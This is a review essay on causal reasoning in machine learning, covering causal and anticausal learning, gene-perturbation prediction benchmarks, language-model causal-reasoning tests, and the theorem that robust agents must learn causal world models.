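Suppose a disease raises body temperature from about 37°C to about 39.5°C. Ten thousand temperature readings without diagnoses will form two clusters, and a few diagnosed patients are enough to show which cluster is which. By contrast, suppose a farmer wants to predict crop yield from rainfall. Ten thousand more rainfall records will show how often it rains, but not how rainfall affects yield.

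*Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains why the temperature readings help. When Y causes X, the separate mechanisms are P(Y) and P(X | Y). Together they determine both P(X), which can be estimated from unlabelled data, and P(Y | X), which the learner is trained to estimate, so P(X) can carry information about P(Y | X).

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen cite the meta-analysis of older benchmarks and similar results for language tasks. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) analyzes the causal case with Bayesian statistics. It finds that extra examples of the cause do not help a learner estimate the mechanism and can even slow learning.

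It is not always obvious whether a task is causal or anticausal. Schölkopf regards recognising handwritten digits as anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the shape on the page. In a dialogue by Arjovsky and colleagues, one character argues that most image recognition is causal, because people look at the picture and then write the label. If people label pictures the same way everywhere, P(label | picture) is stable, which would help explain why ordinary training works so well.

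Unlabelled data offer a way to test these views. Vision networks now learn a great deal from unlabelled pictures, which should be useless if the label were just an effect of the pixels. This favours Schölkopf's view, or at least suggests that how objects produce pictures matters more than how people label them. Both views could be partly right, since people choose labels that match the objects.

### Where causal information should pay

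Conditions most favor a causal predictor when something that indicates the target without causing it changes a lot, while the main causes are in the data and still work as before. The river gauge is an example. Nastl and Hardt suggest two medical examples for future benchmarks: predicting deaths from pneumonia among people outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical record system. A new record system can change what the entries in a patient's file mean without changing the patient's illness.

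Causal information can also help people correct a predictor without discarding any features. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of people with an infection and 10% of people without it. If 10% of those tested are infected, a positive result means a 50% chance of infection. In an outbreak where half of those tested are infected, it means a 90% chance. Someone who knows that the infection causes the test result, and that only the infection rate has changed, can update the predictor using just the new rate. If the test itself had changed, the same correction would give a wrong answer.

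A few labelled cases from the new conditions can make up for incomplete causal knowledge. Kostin and colleagues start with several candidate predictors, each using a set of features that might be stable, then use the new cases to choose among the predictors or combine them. In simulations of the skin cancer model, eight labelled cases were enough after a large shift to bring the error close to the stable predictor's. With only four, the method did noticeably worse after medium-sized shifts.

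They prove that the number of new cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good and bad candidates. A large shift makes Δ large, so a few cases are enough to reject the predictors that have failed. After a mild shift, the candidates may be too similar to tell apart, but choosing the wrong one then adds little error.

This approach still needs a sensible list of candidates. When Kostin and colleagues applied it to the activity of ten genes, no set of features passed ICP's tests, probably because the genes had many hidden confounders. So they had to consider all 512 subsets of the other nine genes, which amounts to having no causal knowledge.

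## Can any method predict the effect of an untried intervention?

In Nastl and Hardt's 16 tasks, nobody had deliberately changed a variable. Cell biology allows a more direct test because researchers can silence genes one at a time, withhold some of the results from a method, and check whether it predicts them.

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, and the gene's expression is the amount of RNA the cell makes from it. A knockout disables a gene completely, while a knockdown only reduces its expression. Most of the experiments below use CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), a knockdown method. In a Perturb-seq experiment, biologists give each cell in a large batch a molecular guide that targets one gene. They then sequence each cell's RNA, which reveals both the guide it received and the expression of thousands of other genes. Cells that instead get a guide matching no gene serve as controls.

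Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers compare averages across groups of cells, as in a randomised trial.

### Did experiments help causal discovery?

*CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) tested causal discovery methods on two Perturb-seq data sets of about 163,000 cells each. One covers knockdowns of 622 genes in K562, a leukaemia cell line, and the other covers knockdowns of 383 genes in RPE1, a retinal cell line. Each method returned a list of arrows between genes. Some methods used data only from control cells, and others also used data from cells with knockdowns.

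The true graph is unknown, so Chevalley and colleagues compared the arrows with databases of known interactions and with cells they had held back. They used two main measures:

- **Mean Wasserstein distance.** For each arrow from A to B, this measures how far knocking down A shifts the distribution of B's expression. If B fell by 2 units in every cell, the distance would be 2. A higher average means that the method found stronger effects.
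- **False omission rate.** This covers pairs where the graph has no path from A to B. It is the share of them in which knocking down A significantly changed B anyway. Even a perfect graph would score about 5%, because the significance test gives a false alarm that often.

A method that lists only a few strong effects does well on the first measure, and one that lists nearly everything does well on the second.

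Methods that used the knockdowns did no better overall than methods that didn't, although the knockdowns should in theory have narrowed down the possible graphs. GIES, a version of the score-based method GES that can use experiments, ranked below GES on both data sets. GRNBoost, which uses decision trees to predict each gene from the others, came first on K562, and the deliberately simple program that sorts variables by variance came first on RPE1. Neither used the knockdowns. The best method that did, a neural network called DCDI-G, came second on K562 and third on RPE1.

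Part of the problem was that most methods could not handle all the genes at once, so Chevalley and colleagues had to split the genes into groups and run the methods on each group separately. Any gene outside a group could then be a hidden confounder. Genes also regulate one another in feedback loops, which a graph without loops cannot represent. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* notes that methods later developed for this benchmark outperformed the established causal ones.

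*CausalBench* mainly held back individual cells, so methods given the knockdown data were trained on other cells with the same gene silenced. It therefore tests whether a method can infer a graph from experimental data, not whether it can predict the result of an experiment that nobody has done.

### Seven networks against simple addition

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) held back whole interventions from training and tested seven deep networks on them. Five of the networks were foundation models, pre-trained on large collections of cells.

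One task was to predict the effect of changing two genes together. The data came from K562 cells in which biologists had raised the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 genes in pairs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the networks on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict the effects of the other half. They repeated this with five random splits.

They compared the networks with an additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs:

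ŷ(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(control)

Each y is a measured average on a logarithmic scale. The same formula also applies to a double knockout. Suppose a third gene has an expression of 64 in control cells, 32 without gene A, and 16 without gene B. In base-2 logarithms these are 6, 5 and 4, so the baseline predicts 5 + 4 − 6 = 3, which is an expression of 8. Losing A halves the expression and losing B quarters it, so losing both should cut it to an eighth.

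The additive prediction is wrong if the genes interact. If A affects the third gene only by activating B, then losing A makes no further difference once B is gone. The third gene's expression stays at 16, and anyone who knew the graph A → B → third gene could predict this. So a good causal model should be able to beat the additive baseline.

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then found 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene. The additive baseline cannot predict interactions, but no network predicted them better than a baseline that always predicts the same expression as in control cells. The networks mostly predicted that two effects would partly cancel or overlap. They rarely predicted that a pair would have a larger effect than the sum of its separate effects, and were usually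 wrong when they did.

### Why the average is hard to beat

The other task was to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that had not been perturbed in the training data. The simplest baseline predicts the average result of all the training interventions, whichever gene is the target. None of the networks in this comparison consistently beat this baseline or a simple linear model. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, found that a simple method beat the leading deep networks. *Systema* reports that predicting averages did about as well as three established methods on ten data sets.

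The average does well because many knockdowns have similar effects. Suppose three knockdowns each lower a growth gene by 3 units, and each also raises a different gene by 1. A fourth knockdown also lowers the growth gene by 3, but raises another gene by 1. If we predict no change for the fourth, the squared error is 9 + 1 = 10. If we predict the average of the first three, the prediction for the growth gene is exactly right and the squared error is 1 + 3 × (1/3)² = 1.33. That is 87% lower, even though the average contains no information about the gene that only the fourth knockdown raises.

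*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) describes a measure of this overlap called systematic variation. It is the average cosine similarity between each intervention's effect and the mean effect, so it is near 1 when all the effects point the same way.

One method consistently beat the average: a linear model that described each gene by the effects of silencing it in another cell line. Descriptions taken from the foundation models, which had been trained on large cell collections, helped only slightly more than random ones. These results fit the idea that information about interventions comes mainly from other interventions. The comparison covers only four data sets from two cell lines, but Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to check the code, which makes a simple mistake less likely.

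### The Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation in California, turned the problem into an annual contest. In 2025 it silenced 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, released some of the results for training, and had teams predict the rest. More than 300 teams made final submissions. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the score combined three measures:

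- how well one could match each predicted effect to the right knockdown (the perturbation discrimination score);
- how many of the significantly changed genes the model identified;
- the average error over all genes.

Almost all the models had a higher average error than a simple baseline. The rules did not penalise this, so the top teams concentrated on the other two measures.

The discrimination score was also flawed. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that it depends heavily on the size of the predictions. Suppose knockdown P raises two genes by 3 each, while knockdown Q raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. A model predicts that P will raise both by 0.5. Adding up the absolute differences, this prediction is 5 away from P's true effect and 2 away from Q's, so the score counts it as a wrong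 match. Multiplied by 100, the prediction is 94 away from P's effect and 100 away from Q's, so it counts as a correct match, even though it predicts a rise of 50 in each gene when the true rise is 3. Liu's team scaled its predictions and came third.

The winning team, from the company BioMap, combined a neural network with simple statistics such as how often each gene had changed in the training data. The team had found that neural networks alone did not consistently beat statistical baselines on two of the three measures. The Arc Institute added a prize based on seven measures, which went to a team from Altos Labs. Turbine's *Correcting Cell Count Bias Improves Perturbation Effect Estimates and Virtual Cell Models* (2026) says that the company's team came third on the leaderboard for that prize. Its entry, which Turbine describes as a regression model, predicted averaged profiles instead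 of individual cells.

The 2026 contest was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that teams received no training set, only the unperturbed state of each cell line and a list of genes to silence. They could use any other data. The final test covered three unfamiliar cell lines, and the score combined six measures. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) gives the results:

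| Team | Score | Main resources |
|---|---|---|
| Illumina, a gene-sequencing company | 0.4399 | Its own atlas of knockdowns in more than 200 cell lines |
| FlowState, two independent researchers | 0.3348 | 222 public data sets covering 86 cell contexts |
| X-team, from the drug company Xaira | 0.3263 | A foundation model trained on 37 million cells, plus earlier experiments |

Most of the interventions had already been tried in other cells, though not in these. Public data included knockdowns of 277 of the 300 genes in K562 cells, and of 298 in two other lines. The top five teams all started from measured effects in other cells and adjusted them to the new cells. Even X-team did not rely on its foundation model alone.

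The ten best models on the validation data adjusted their predictions too little between cell lines. Their predicted effects for the same knockdown in different cell lines had a similarity of 0.77–0.89, compared with 0.55 for the measured effects. The models also predicted too many changes. A knockdown typically changed 22–44 genes significantly, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said that the models did not yet add much to looking up the measurement from another cell line.

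### Noise, scoring or missing causes?

Noisy measurement is part of the explanation. Sequencing misses many RNA molecules, and a knockdown may work better in some cells than in others. Estimates based on few cells are especially unreliable, and Turbine found that correcting for unequal cell counts significantly improved its models' scores. But noise affects every method tested on the same data, so it cannot explain why seven networks did worse than addition. Most of the interactions the networks missed were also too large to be due to chance.

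Noise can make a method look better than it is. *AmbiModBench* (2026) cites evidence that reusing control cells inflates scores. Subtracting the same controls from both the predicted and the measured expression puts any random error in the controls into both differences, which makes them seem to agree.

The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement about which models are best. *Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) points out that some genes respond to almost every intervention, so a model can get a good overall score just by identifying those genes. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) found that every model it tested could roughly reproduce a cell's expression after a knockdown, but predicted the change itself with only modest accuracy. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* says that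 some newer benchmarks have found measures on which foundation models do better than simple baselines, and it describes the question as open. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (October 2026) still reported limited agreement on which kind of model works best.

Better measures would probably not turn these results into a success, though. The networks performed worse than the additive baseline on several measures, and the 2026 models still made overly similar predictions after the Arc Institute broadened its scoring.

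Those similar predictions are the best evidence that the models lack causal structure. A model of the mechanisms in each cell type should be able to explain why the same knockdown has different effects in different cells. Noise may account for some of the gap between 0.55 and 0.77–0.89, because random errors make measured effects look less alike than they are. But the earlier comparison showed the same weakness, with several networks predicting nearly the same expression for most genes whichever gene was targeted.

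Existing causal methods may not be able to supply what is missing. *CausalBench* tested such methods on data from thousands of cells with knockdowns, and most made little use of that data. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* tested a baseline that infers a network of genes and passes each effect along its links. GEARS, a deep network, beat this baseline but was among the networks that later failed to consistently beat the average. More interventional data may help as much as a better causal method. Illumina's large lead is consistent with this, although its methods also differed from its rivals'.

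### How far the result carries

So far, the best predictor of an untried intervention's effect in a cell is the effect of the same intervention in another type of cell. For an untried pair of genes, the best predictor is the sum of their separate effects. Both rules are statistical in form, but they depend on experiments and on a causal assumption about what stays the same between cell types or when two interventions are combined. Neither pre-training on passive records nor the causal discovery methods in *CausalBench* replaced those experiments.

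Cells are an unusually hard case because they contain thousands of variables linked in loops, many important variables are hidden, and each cell provides only one snapshot. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* calls RNA a "fingerprint" of an internal state that nobody can observe. Failure to predict interventions in cells is therefore weak evidence about systems with few variables and a known structure, such as the Kepler telescope, or about AI agents that can experiment freely in games.

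Cells are an easy case in another respect, because biologists can carry out thousands of interventions and repeat each one in hundreds of cells. An economist studying a new tax may have only a few past reforms to learn from, all in countries that differ in many other ways. If a method cannot predict better than an average or a sum in cells, there is little reason to trust it in economics, where its errors would be far harder to detect.

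## Can a model learn about causes from text and passive records?

People have written down the results of many experiments, from clinical trials to attempts at fixing a dripping tap. Language models learn from this writing without running the experiments, much as an economist with only a few past reforms to study can read what others learned from them. Researchers disagree about whether the models learn about causes this way or only how people talk about causes.

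### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models repeat causal statements without having a causal model. Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by working it out from weather records, which takes causal assumptions, or by reading that mountain tops are cold because they are high. A causal fact learned by reading is a piece of data like any other, and a program can learn which causal facts go together much as it learns grammar. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models do this when they answer causal questions correctly. If so, models should fail on causes that nobody has written about.

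The usual reply is that text contains more than observations. A trial report that gives recovery rates of 70% with a treatment and 60% without it is interventional data, even for a reader who didn't run the trial. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem is about passive data, so it doesn't rule out learning from such reports. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it only by reading or hearing about it. So the models clearly have causal information, and the remaining dispute is whether they can apply it to cases the text does not cover.

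Text is a biased record, though. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews evidence that GPT models tend to infer causal links between events where there are none. This may be because people write "led to" or "therefore" when one event causes another, but rarely write that two events were unrelated.

### Pearl and the firing squad

In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Pearl said that all the achievements of deep learning were "stuck there on the level of associations". He had proposed a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine is given a simple story and answers causal questions about it. In his standard story, a captain signals to two riflemen, both fire, and the prisoner dies. One causal question is whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had held his fire. The answer is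 no, because the second would still have fired.

Five years later Pearl tried this on ChatGPT. He told his co-author in Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, that the program first answered that shooting people is dangerous, but after some prompting gave an answer he graded A+. Pearl said he had to reconsider his proof that observational data cannot answer causal questions, because he had not considered that the data might be text containing causal information. He still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, and predicted that it would need prompting from scratch for a story about inoculations with the same causal structure.

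In the summer of 2026, Pearl put the point differently, telling Ryan Peterman in *Turing Award Winner* that language models do not break the rule because they summarise what doctors and other authors had already concluded from the data. This version is more accurate, since the theorem still holds. Pearl doubts that language models alone will reach human-level intelligence, and would combine them with the calculus of interventions and counterfactuals. He agreed ("Sure") when Peterman asked whether robots could supply some of what is missing by experimenting and feeding the results back into a language model.

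Wu and Yu argue in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation* that GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI, but that causal models are still valuable. In *Passing Pearl's Mini-Turing Test*, Tiehen expects language models to pass Pearl's test eventually, but considers the test flawed because a model could pass it without grasping interventions or counterfactuals. Tiehen is right that answers about familiar stories are weak evidence of such a grasp, since the firing squad example appears in a well-known book.

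### A driver whose brake light predicts braking

Recordings of skilled people at work are another kind of passive record. The obvious way to learn from them is to train a network to do what the person did in each situation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) explains how this can fail, using the example of a car that learns from videos of a human driver. The videos show the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes.

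Suppose a film has 1,000 frames, the driver brakes for a pedestrian from frame 501 to frame 550, and the light lags one frame behind the brake. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in frame 501, when the driver first brakes and the light is still off, and in frame 551, when the driver has stopped braking and the light is still on. It is right in the other 998 frames, so it scores 99.8%. But if the car then drives itself by this rule, starting with the light off, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car brakes.

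Like the river gauge, the dashboard light is an effect that a learner mistakes for a useful guide. Nobody had to move the light to make it misleading, because conditions changed as soon as the network took over from the driver. Covering the dashboard would have prevented the accident, so the network would have driven better with less information. De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in video games and simulated robots, where imitators did worse if they could see the previous action.

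One remedy is to train a network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find the right subset. To find it, researchers either let the network act for a few rounds and measure how well it does, or ask an expert what to do in selected situations. Both methods supply information that the passive recordings lack.

Language models also learn by imitation and can go wrong in a similar way. Someone who writes a confident diagnosis has usually seen the test results, so a model that has just generated one may continue as if test results supported it.

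### Learning to experiment by watching others

A record can be passive for the learner even if somebody intervened to produce it. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents on such records. The agents never acted during training and only learned to imitate an expert that first experimented on a system to find out what affected what, then used the result to reach a goal.

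The idea is that an imitator can copy the expert's strategy instead of its conclusions. The strategy is to set each variable in turn, see what changes, and then use whichever works, which is also useful in systems the expert never encountered. The record shows everything the expert's next move depends on, whereas it doesn't show the driver's reason for braking. When the agent follows the strategy in a new system, it produces its own interventional data.

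Lampinen and colleagues left certain causal links out of all the training examples. In tests, the agents found these links by experimenting and used them to reach their goals. They could also experiment on sets of variables that had not appeared in training. In a more complex environment with images, agents needed written explanations along with the expert's actions. With explanations, they could learn the right rule even from examples in which several properties always occurred together, so the examples alone could not show which one mattered. A language model trained only to predict the next word could do a text version of the task when its prompt included a few examples with explanations.

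These results disprove the claim that a passive learner cannot learn how to find causes. They provide less evidence about how well this works outside small simulations, because the expert was a program that experimented efficiently, and most human writing leaves out failed attempts.

### Calculating from a stated graph

Tests of causal reasoning in language models measure three abilities: recalling known causes, calculating what follows from causes given in the question, and finding unknown causes. Two early tests focused on calculation.

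*CLadder* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) has about 10,000 yes-or-no questions covering all three levels of Pearl's ladder. Each question describes a causal graph in words and gives some probabilities. Some use invented words so that a model cannot answer from memory. For example, a question of this kind could describe a graph in which zuph affects glimx, both affect xyfo, and nothing else matters.

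| | Share with glimx | Xyfo rate with glimx | Xyfo rate without glimx |
|---|---|---|---|
| With zuph | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Without zuph | 20% | 80% | 30% |

Leaving aside its effect through glimx, does zuph make xyfo more likely?

Without zuph, the rate of xyfo is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. Adding zuph while keeping glimx at 20%, its rate without zuph, removes the effect through glimx and gives a xyfo rate of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. So the answer is no, because the direct effect of zuph lowers the rate by 14 percentage points. This is a counterfactual question, since it concerns cases that have zuph but keep the glimx they would have had without it. Someone who compared only the overall rates, 0.74 with zuph and 0.40 without, would answer yes.

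GPT-4 answered about 62% of the questions in CLadder correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. A prompt that led it through the reasoning step by step raised this to about 70%.

*Can large language models infer causation from correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues) introduces Corr2Cause, a task of deciding which causal claims follow from a list of associations. For example, suppose A and B are each associated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden confounders and faithfulness holds, A must cause C, for the same reason that a flat battery and an empty tank both had to be causes in the garage example. But if A and C are associated and become independent given B, it does not follow that A causes B, because a chain and a fork would both fit.

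GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100 on Corr2Cause, a test of inferring causation from correlation, as Roy and Parbhoo (2026) recount in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. Further training on such questions raised the score of a small model, LLaMA-7B, to 92.0. But models trained this way did far worse when the variables were renamed, so they had learned a shortcut.

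Roy and Parbhoo argue that no amount of this training would help. They treat a language model as a scorer that compares texts using a fixed measure of similarity. If δ is the difference between two candidate answers under that measure, their scores can differ by at most Bκ√(2δ), where B limits the size of the model's weights and κ limits the size of its internal description of a text. As the number of variables grows, δ shrinks towards zero, and the model can no longer tell right answers from wrong ones.

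The inequality is correct, but we can conclude little from it about current models because it assumes that training hardly changes what the network treats as similar. The paper's main example is a chain and a fork that produce identical statements, so the best answer any reasoner could give is "cannot tell". Its new test of up to 24 variables is also poor evidence, because a program that always answers "no" would get all 18,000 questions right.

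Roy and Parbhoo's method avoids the limit by having an ordinary program choose the graph. The language model proposes candidate graphs and answers questions such as "Would C change if someone set A?", and the program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate. On the original Corr2Cause, the method performs as well as the models that were given further training. But nobody actually sets A, so the answers contain no new facts about the world. The method helps with calculation, and a current model that can write and run code could do something similar by itself.

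### Reasoning from a passage

Most causal questions come without a graph. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, tested whether models can reason from 4,145 short passages, each with one question per level and five possible answers. In their example, a clot blocks a patient's artery, and the heart muscle is damaged over four hours while nobody treats it. A model has to say what cut off the blood supply, what a procedure to reopen the artery would do, and whether earlier detection would have reduced the damage. Li and colleagues kept only causes and effects that language models did not connect without the passage, so recall should be of little use. These are the scores without worked examples in the prompt:

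| | Cause given in the passage | Effect of a new action | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 78.0% | 67.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The left-hand column measures reading comprehension, since the passage gives the cause. A model with only 4 billion parameters does nearly as well on it as much larger ones. The tasks in the other two columns require some reasoning, and the gap between models and people on them is wide. Better models and prompts narrow this gap, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 77.5% on counterfactuals when the prompt included worked examples.

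Part of the gap may come from how the test defines a mistake. About half of the counterfactual errors by a related model, Gemini 3 Flash, contained information that the passage did not support. Some of that information could be true, and a doctor would be expected to use it, but the test counts it as wrong. Zhao and colleagues add that METER's passages come mostly from Wikipedia and news reports, and that multiple-choice questions can reward superficial shortcuts.

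Open questions avoid that problem but are harder to mark. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, asked six models 220 questions such as what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. GPT-5.5 came first with 64.62 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. GPT-5.4 marked the answers. Half the score was for covering the points in a prepared list, and half was for clearly stating each causal link the answer relied on. A clear but false explanation could do well on the second half, and an automatic marker may favour a model from its own family. The scores show gaps in the explanations, but they don't mean that GPT-5.5 was wrong about a third of the time.

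### Recalling results that defy intuition

When some day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) collected 40 published findings on the effects of policies, about half of which contradict what most people would expect, and asked language models what each policy did. GPT-5.2 was right in 96.3% of trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 74.7% and GPT-4.1 in 67.6%.

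On the harder questions, where models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, the counter-intuitive findings were no harder on average than the obvious ones (69% against 68%). But this average covers five ways of asking, and they had very different effects. The last column here is worked out from the published averages:

| How the question was put | Counter-intuitive findings | All other findings |
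|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 70% | 73% |
| With a request to think step by step | 84% | 97% |
| With a made-up claim that analysts saw no effect | 42% | 31% |

Thinking step by step helped with both kinds of finding, but less when the truth was surprising. The made-up consensus lowered accuracy the most, to close to the 33% that guessing would give, even though the models often answered correctly when nobody misled them.

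The models did no better on more heavily cited findings, and the paper takes this as evidence against the idea that models just recite what they have read. The day-care study is one of the best known in behavioural economics, yet the models were right about it only 39% of the time. The evidence is weak, because all 40 findings were chosen for being prominent enough to have probably appeared in the training data. The test cannot separate recalling a result from reasoning towards it. It does show that GPT-5.2 could give the right answer nearly every time and that the other three models were much less reliable.

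### Finding causes by experiment

Psychologists study how people find unknown causes with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up when certain objects are on it. Adults who only watch the box struggle if it needs two particular objects at once. Precup (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, reports that adults do substantially better when they can choose what to put on the box. Some leading language models came close to human accuracy on the same task, but often needed more tests. The task was harder for both people and models when two objects had to be present together.

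*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a much harder task. An agent takes charge of a simulated system, such as a greenhouse, whose output has dropped. The agent can set about 25 controls to any level, and it has 15 experiments to find the problem and recommend a repair. The controls have realistic names, but the program assigns their causal roles at random, so knowledge from books is as likely to mislead as to help. To pass, the agent must recommend a repair that achieves at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of what was wrong.

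GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the open-weight models stayed below 4%. Repairs alone, without the explanation, were more common. How often they worked depended heavily on the kind of fault:

| What the agent had to work out | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single setting reaches a hidden cause | 83% | 61% | 65% |
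| That the records point in the wrong direction | 56% | 39% | 38% |
| That two controls work mainly in combination | 61% | 50% | 3% |
| That two separate causes both need fixing | 6% | 0% | 2% |
| That a treatment helps one group and harms another | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The GPT figures come from only 18 runs per row, so 6% is a single success.

Chen and colleagues traced where the investigations stopped. In its first run, GPT-6 Astra tested a relevant control in isolation in 94% of cases, and in the helpful direction in 89%. But it tried a working repair in only half of cases. In the rest, it had usually missed a second control or the right dose. Claude Opus 5.5 more often went wrong earlier, testing a relevant control in the helpful direction in just 44% of cases. Agents that tried a working repair almost always recommended it.

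Limited memory caused some of the failures. The agents normally saw only their latest result and their own notes. When GPT-6 Astra could see the full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

A short script that ranks the controls by how strongly they are associated with the output, then tests them in that order, produces a working repair in 51% of cases, against 53% for GPT-6 Astra, the best agent. The script had all its data in memory, which the agents did not, and it could not explain the fault well. Even so, most of what the best agent achieved here required only listing associations and testing them.

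Running experiments helps the models. When Claude Opus 5.5 could run 30 experiments instead of 15, its pass rate rose by 13 percentage points. In a companion test, agents answered set questions about simpler systems, such as which treatment helps without harming a protected group. Claude Opus 5.5 got 49% right by guessing from the description and between 83% and 94% when it could collect data, although the guesses were scored on a larger set of questions. GPT-6 Astra scored lower, between 41% and 77% depending on how the developers organised its work. Agents had only four turns, and writing code used them up. A program designed to choose informative experiments scored 96%.

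ACED covers the newest models of these tests, but it predates GPT-6.2 Astra. The newest models in METER and the policy test were several versions old by the end of 2026, so their scores are best read as lower limits for newer models.

### What would settle the dispute

Pearl told Peterman that he would change his mind if a system could work as a scientist when given raw data on patients, instead of articles about them, and allowed to run some experiments. He thinks language models cannot do this without the articles.

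ACED comes close to this test because its greenhouse is invented, so a model cannot have read which control has which role. A model that could only repeat written causal statements would hardly ever pass, and GPT-6 Astra passes in 43% of cases. This is evidence against the strict form of the causal-parrots view. The model probably copied the method of changing one thing at a time from text, as Lampinen and colleagues' agents copied theirs, and a defender of the view could raise this as an objection. But a method that finds new causes is useful whatever its source, and science students learn it from books too.

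A better test would present the same causal system under three descriptions: one with familiar names, one with meaningless labels, and one with names that suggest the wrong causes. A model that relies on recall would do well only with the familiar names. A similar test of Pearl's prediction about the inoculation story could check whether a model that solves one story also solves others with the same structure.

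Within each description, some models would get only passive records, some the results of another investigator's experiments, and some a budget for running their own. They would have to predict the effect of each combination of controls before trying it, because trial and error can find a working combination without a causal model. People and simple scripts would get the same budget. The system should also be physical, such as the light tunnel with unlabelled dials, because every test of experimenting described here used either a toy box or a simulation that follows its own equations exactly.

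If a model did equally well under all three descriptions, predicted untried combinations and clearly beat the scripts, the claim that it only repeats what people have written would be hard to defend. If it beat the scripts only when the names were familiar, Zečević and colleagues would be right about what matters most in practice.

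## Must a capable agent have a causal model?

In the greenhouse test, a short script that ranked controls by association found working repairs almost as often as the best AI agent. So an agent can have some success without much of a causal model. But in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent needs one to keep making good decisions as its environment changes. If an agent decides almost as well as possible under a large enough set of changes, someone can work out the causal graph and its associated probabilities from the agent's decisions alone.

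### Where the best decision flips

Here is a version of one of their examples, with invented numbers. An infection may or may not cause inflammation. A doctor cannot test for either and must decide whether to give a painkiller to a whole group of patients. The drug adds 3 points for a patient with inflammation, and its side effects subtract 1 point for a patient without it.

An outsider wants to know whether the infection causes inflammation, but can observe only the doctor's decisions. The outsider asks about groups in which an earlier treatment has cleared the infection alone in a share q of the patients, and both conditions in the rest. Suppose that 40% of the patients who lost only the infection have inflammation. The drug is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points to them on average, so its average value in the mixed group is

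0.6q − (1 − q)

This is zero when q = 0.625. A doctor who always makes the best decision will withhold the drug when q is below that share and give it when q is above. The outsider doesn't know the 40%, but can try different values of q to find where the doctor's decision changes, then work backwards from that value to the 40%.

Next, the outsider asks about groups in which everyone in the share q has the infection. If the decision now flips at 35.7%, the inflammation rate among these patients must be 70%. Setting the infection from outside raised the rate from 40% to 70%, so the infection is a cause of inflammation.

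Real doctors make mistakes. Regret is the gap between the value of a decision and the value of the best one. A mistake near the flip costs little because the two options are almost equally good, so a doctor with low regret may flip slightly early or late. This blurs the outsider's estimates:

| | Infection cleared | Infection in everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Share at which the best decision flips | 62.5% | 35.7% |
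| Inflammation rate, if the doctor is perfect | 40% | 70% |
| Possible estimates, if regret is at most 0.1 | 36–44% | 64–78% |
| Possible estimates, if regret is at most 0.5 | 27–80% | 47–100% |

If regret is at most 0.1, the two ranges do not overlap, so the outsider can still tell that the infection matters. If the limit is 0.5, the ranges overlap and the outsider can't be sure.

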